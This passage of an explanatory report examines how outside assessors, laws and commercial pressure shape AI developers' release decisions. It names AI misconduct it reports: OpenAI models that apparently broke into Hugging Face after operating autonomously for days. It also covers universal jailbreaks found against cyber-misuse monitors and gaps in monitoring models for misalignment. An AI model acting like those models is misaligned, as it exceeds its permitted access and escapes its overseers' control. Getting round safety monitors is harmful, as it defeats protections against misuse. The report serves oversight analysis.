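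An employee worried about a release is unlikely to say so through a process that notifies the employer first. October's dismissals make this a practical concern. Charnock and colleagues value interviews and meetings partly because assessors can use them to compare the company's formal account with what its staff have seen.

Six people who spend four months on a few well-defined claims may learn more than a team that briefly inspects the whole company. But they depend on OpenAI having chosen the right claims, and they are less likely to find a problem nobody thought to look for.

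#### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access, redactions or other conditions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. The dispute can then go to OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. This escalation process is the part of the pilot closest to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. They want a designated senior employee to be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns to reach the board or a similar body. They name OpenAI's committee as an example. In time, they would add a government body for particularly serious concerns that internal oversight had failed to resolve.

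OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which generally restrict whom an assessor may work for afterwards. Such rules reduce the temptation to soften a report in the hope of a job. In US banking, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and can screen the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. It may improve OpenAI's models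 without giving outsiders much reassurance.

#### Control over publication

Transluce and Apollo can each explain how redactions affected their conclusions, but their terms differ. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns.

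Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models, which have not yet been approved for release and which outsiders know least about. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so someone with power over a release should see them, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and careless remarks, but it seriously restricts Apollo when a finding concerns an informal practice that leaves few records, such as staff learning to ignore an alarm.

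Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the assessor keeping editorial control and redactions narrowly limited. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Apollo's redaction terms come fairly close to the recommended limits. They are better than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, under which OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

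OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, Constantin reported in September (*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). This is clearly right for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less obviously right for a finding that a company released a model on poor evidence, because publishing that finding would not make the model more dangerous.

OpenAI's arrangement departs most from the recommendations in how long assessors are present. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, because developers keep changing their models, permissions and monitors. Transluce expects a broader follow-up in early 2027, but OpenAI could change the system between visits. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to allow, and that the result still falls short of Altman's promise.

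### What the law requires

Legal duties apply whether or not a developer likes its assessors, but most of them require a company to report on itself.

| Rules | Reporting on internal use | Who receives it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | None of the reports |
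| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly risk summaries | State regulators | None of the reports |
| EU Code of Practice | A general safety framework; serious incidents at any stage; a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market | The EU's AI Office | Qualified outside evaluators test models |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both laws also require developers to review their own frameworks every year. The European code goes further on responsibility inside the company by requiring signatories to assign someone to assess whether their management of severe risks is adequate and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues argue that an internal audit team could do this, but the code lets the company choose, and it could pick someone much less independent.

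Illinois' SB 315 addresses this question most directly. It requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they have complied with its requirements, which include publishing a framework for severe risks. A good audit could show whether a company had kept its written promises, but a company with vague promises could pass without having made its models much safer.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify three weaknesses in how the rules cover internal use, one of which is scope. The California and New York laws cover internal use explicitly but rely on undefined terms such as "extensively". EU law covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. It could be hard to tell whether that exemption applies to a model that helps design its successor.

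The rules also assume that a system stays roughly the same between reports. Staff can retrain an internal model, connect it to new tools or widen its permissions at any time, and neither state law specifies which changes require a new disclosure. Even an ordinary quarterly schedule can miss the whole period before a launch. Suppose that a developer files a summary every 91 days and that staff use a model for 42 days before the public hears of it, as with Mythos Preview. If those 42 days are equally likely to begin at any point in the cycle, the chance that a summary falls due during them is

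42/91 ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

In the other 54% of cases, the regulator gets no scheduled summary while the model is secret. Delaney and colleagues would close much of this gap by tying reports to internal deployment instead of a fixed schedule. A developer would have to file a report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why the model was safe to deploy.

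The third gap Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators know only what developers tell them. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. Regulators also cannot ask sensible questions about a model they do not know exists. Delaney and colleagues suggest making the reports more useful by adding indicators of the means, motive and opportunity that a misbehaving model or an employee would have to cause harm. Developers would share the indicators about employees mainly with regulators, in confidence. The improved reports would still be the company's own account, and none of these rules requires an official to inspect the secure environment before a model leaves it.

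### Whether an auditor can delay a release

No auditor, reviewer or assessor described here has a disclosed power to hold a model back. They can delay a release only by persuading someone who has that power.

Schuett describes how internal audit might have worked with GPT-4. Auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessments. They could have reported serious ones to the board, which might have opened an investigation and had staff repeat the work with better methods. This could have delayed the release by weeks or months.

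OpenAI now has a similar route, since its Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings and can halt a release. At Anthropic, the Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. The trustees could presumably request an outside review and withhold approval until they had read it. This is probably the closest either company comes to letting an outside check delay a decision, but it covers only one kind of argument, and a Risk Report does not have to precede a launch.

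Both routes depend on the findings arriving in time. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases, slightly shorter than Apollo's four-month assignment, so an assessor who starts work on one model may finish after its successor has launched. Charnock and colleagues point out that assessors can test models during training without delaying their release. This makes developers more willing to take part, but it also lets them launch a model before the results are ready.

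Other industries have stronger arrangements. In US meat production, a company cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. An equivalent rule for AI would bar staff from starting to use a model until an assessor had examined the evidence and signed off. A weaker rule would only require the company to answer an assessor's written concerns before the model moved to the next stage. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in developers' decisions.

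Giving assessors more power would make their selection more contentious. OpenAI chose the organisations in its pilot and can decline to extend it, so an assessor who blocked a profitable launch might not be invited back. A legal duty to undergo audits would require the company to have an auditor, but under the Illinois rule the developer still hires that auditor.

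## How commercial pressure acts on the decision

A developer that postpones a launch loses sales and may lose customers to a rival, and everyone involved in the decision knows this. The pressure can lead a company to run the required tests faster, rewrite a rule, publish the evidence late, or interpret unclear wording in a way that allows the launch. It seldom leads to an open breach of a rule. Each of these responses can have an innocent explanation, because tests get faster and some rules are badly written, so the developers' replies deserve as much attention as the complaints.

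### Less time to test

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen, according to a Washington Post story republished by the Sun Journal. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. One person familiar with the matter told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

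OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

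The fallback was a good idea because it let leaders reject the new version without giving up the date. But it only helped if the results were bad enough to alarm someone quickly. Ambiguous results take the longest to judge, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its testers just days for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the story, says that it relied on eight people familiar with the matter and that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months they had for GPT-4. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported a milder complaint from METR, which had evaluated OpenAI's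 o3 model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around it. METR expected that more effort would produce higher scores.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, published four days after the story. OpenAI writes there that it can now improve its models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that keep up, plus occasional "deep dives" by experts to check those tests. This is a possible defence, since a few days of automated tests may well be enough if a new model differs little from the last one. But if the model is a large step up, somebody has to ask for the slower expert work, which is harder when the launch date is close.

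Outside testers still had little time with some models in 2026. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and only two of them included fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Other testers had more time but did not test the finished product. Before launching its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February, OpenAI had outsiders spend 3,526 hours attacking the monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The testers worked with earlier models, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration several times during the testing. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a safeguard for every request in a test set. OpenAI decided that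 it would fix these but that they did not need to delay the launch, partly because it had other layers of protection.

In April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute was unable to test that version properly. Besides enough time, testers therefore need access to the version that customers will get, and they need to finish early enough for the company to act on what they find.

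### A footnote eight days before a launch

Anthropic's policy in early 2025 grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. A model that could substantially help someone build chemical or biological weapons needed level 3 (ASL-3), which included a security standard to keep thieves from copying the model's weights. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the standard had to stop. The only exception had been highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amendment extended it to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

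Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have honestly acknowledged the limits of what any company can do against a skilled engineer whom it trusts. Anthropic had also planned some protection against insiders, including a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights. But employees are among the people best placed to steal a model, and the company narrowed the standard shortly before it would have had to meet it. Under the old text, Anthropic might have had to wait until it could show that its defences would stop such an insider.

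### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until then, it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not put those measures in place. Version 3.0 dropped that language. It also turned some of the most demanding protections, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

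The new version also removed the threshold for automating entry-level research and the requirement to write an "affirmative case" once a model crossed it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on every developer. If it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has set out this reasoning in detail. In simplified form, let *a* be the risk that Anthropic's own models would add if it continued, and *b* the extra risk from everyone else if it paused. Pausing lowers the total risk only if

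*a* > *b*.

This is a serious argument, and it would apply even to a company with no interest in profit. But nobody can measure *b*, and a company that earns money by continuing has a reason to overestimate it. A pause might also reduce *b*. GovAI notes that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments or other companies to act.

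Anthropic also argues that the old rules gave it a bad incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or even a pause. The difficulties with the research threshold in February are consistent with this explanation, but also with the less flattering one that the company removed an obstacle shortly before reaching it.

GovAI's researchers first reacted badly to the rewrite and then became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and its promise to do so had always had an escape clause. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI prefers an honest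 statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. It also welcomes the new Risk Reports and a public Roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding.

Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firm, and some think it was stronger than the company now suggests. If a developer can rewrite a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, the commitment does not bind the developer in the one situation it was made for.

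That objection applies to every voluntary policy, but some are harder to abandon than others. A published promise to pause makes it harder to go ahead, because journalists and regulators can point out that the developer broke it. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies a launch would probably cause less of a scandal, as GovAI acknowledges. On the other hand, Anthropic had to drop the promise in public and explain why, so outsiders could see what they had lost.

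Version 3 did not weaken any protection already in place. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. An outside party reviews each year whether the company has met its main procedural commitments. The policy probably describes how Anthropic would behave more truthfully than the one it replaced, but it is a weaker check on release. GovAI also worries that other companies will copy the looser promises without the added reporting.

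### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI presents the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

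OpenAI's reasoning is similar to Anthropic's. If criminals can already get dangerous help from another company's model, refusing it on ChatGPT achieves less. The public notice is valuable because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead is based partly on this kind of comparison. OpenAI's clause has no similar requirement.

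OpenAI's rivals also influence its ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI's commitments to give public notice and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's apply when it formally reduces its requirements, not when the group makes this judgment. A careless release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to announce the change.

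Small concessions can also add up. Suppose that several developers take turns to relax their safeguards, each comparing itself with the latest baseline, and that each step raises the overall risk by 5%. No single step looks meaningful, but after ten of them the risk has grown by a factor of

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

an increase of 63%. Measuring every change against a fixed date would prevent this. OpenAI already does something similar for capabilities, where it compares the help a model gives with the tools that were available in 2021.

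### Documents that arrive after the launch

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, and published the first model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

That may well be true, and a late document does not make a model more dangerous. But "experimental" described Google's plans for the product, which the public could already use. Writing for publication forces staff to organize the evidence and notice what is missing. If they can do this after the launch, they will find any gaps too late to affect the decision. Outsiders also lose the chance to question the evidence while the company is still paying attention to it.

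A company can also leave a version out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, published with the 2026 release, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best documented dispute over how to read a rule concerns two columns of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column lists the safeguards that a model with High cyber capability needs. These include protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. In the neighbouring column, OpenAI explains that a model able to get past the company's controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

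GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company released it on February 5, 2026, without the full safeguards against misalignment. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not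 confirm or deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's reading is possible, because the column on risk gives the reason for the safeguards, and people often interpret a rule in light of its purpose. But the other column contains the instructions for staff, and it supports the Midas Project's reading.

The system card is stronger evidence against OpenAI than the wording is. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, while it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did not yet have evidence of it. Yet US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy,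 it would probably have needed the safeguards under either reading of the wording.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to build better monitoring before its staff could use the model on a large scale.

The dispute returned in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after reportedly operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean …* (2026), several experts argued that the models might even have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed that the definition of that level left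 room for dispute. The definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used in the attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and pointed to its review of the incident.

### What developers have given up

There is also good evidence that developers accept real costs for safety. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power and must monitor everything, the share left for the work itself is

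1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.833, or 83.3%.

It therefore gives up about a sixth of the work it could otherwise have done, though OpenAI cautions that the loss varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI later extended similar monitoring to customers who use Astra with tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost".

Developers have given up time and sales. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI's delay of Astra may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI also accepted that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work by businesses and government agencies (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

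For the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, OpenAI set its cyber monitor to catch as much as possible, even though this meant false alarms. In a deliberately difficult test, only 24% of the answers the monitor flagged deserved it. OpenAI thus accepted annoying customers to prevent misuse, but in the same launch it read the rule on misalignment narrowly. Commercial pressure seems to weaken some safeguards more than others, and it may be strongest where a safeguard would slow down the company's own researchers.

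Some of these sacrifices also make business sense. A second break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have been very bad for OpenAI. Withholding a model can also help sell it. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called the warnings about Mythos "incredible marketing", though he was talking about a competitor. The August decision on Astra is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI delayed its most important research over a danger it had not yet confirmed.

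### Telling caution from convenience

Suspicious timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies often discover the faults in a rule when they first have to apply it, so an honest developer will also change some rules just before a launch. Suppose that an honest developer has a 30% chance of loosening a given rule at that point, and that a developer who puts launches first has a 60% chance. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing one such change, put the chance of the second kind at

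0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 67%.

After three independent changes, the chance rises to

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.3³) ≈ 89%.

One footnote therefore proves little, but a series of changes that loosen the rules should worry people. Changes that make a rule stricter should ease that worry, and OpenAI made several in the summer of 2026.

How a company treats an unproven danger is better evidence. A cautious developer should give the danger the same weight whether or not this would delay a launch. OpenAI did this for Astra's cyber capability, but not for GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. It also helps if someone with less to gain from the launch approves changes to the company's policy. Anthropic's board approves such changes, whereas at OpenAI the leadership that decides on launches also makes the final decision on the framework.

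Developers could also remove much of the temptation by delaying when looser rules take effect, for example by promising that they will apply only to models that begin training after the announcement. Under such a promise, OpenAI's clarification would not have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, nor Anthropic's footnote to Claude Opus 4. A company would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for a few more months, but that seems acceptable, and a company that needed an exception could publicly ask its board for one.

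### Why it is hard to agree to wait

If pausing alone achieves little, the obvious answer is for developers to pause together. Even developers who all want this may fail to do it. Suppose that a developer values a joint wait at 3, a race in which everyone goes ahead at 1, going ahead while its rival waits at 2, and waiting while its rival goes ahead at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival will wait, then waiting is worth 3*p* and going ahead is worth

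2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1.

Waiting is the better choice only if 3*p* > *p* + 1, which means that *p*, the chance that rivals wait, must be above one half. If four rivals are each independently 80% likely to wait, the chance that all of them do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a single defector is enough to make waiting fail, the developer should therefore go ahead, even though it would prefer that everybody waited. If getting ahead of a waiting rival were worth 3 or more, waiting would never be the better choice, however likely rivals were to wait.

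Developers can raise *p* by letting others verify what they do, but this means revealing information that competitors want. Mistrust makes this harder, as do leaks like the one about Astra that the dismissed OpenAI researchers complained about.

Some competitors may also stay outside any agreement. In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. If the developers of those models waited longer than that while DeepSeek continued, they might lose their lead to a company outside the agreement. A short, defined delay to finish specific safeguards is therefore much easier to agree on than an open-ended pause.

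US antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, and a good motive is not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement.

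The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, because executives can express similar opinions without making one. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against detailed talks. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow discussions about safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could at least tell companies whether they may share test results or agree on a minimum safeguard without also agreeing on launch dates.

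A law that made every developer wait until it met the same condition would avoid most of these problems, because the companies would be obeying the state rather than each other. GovAI argues that Anthropic's own reasoning commits it to pushing harder for such rules than it has so far. Karnofsky answers that sufficient regulation does not look likely.
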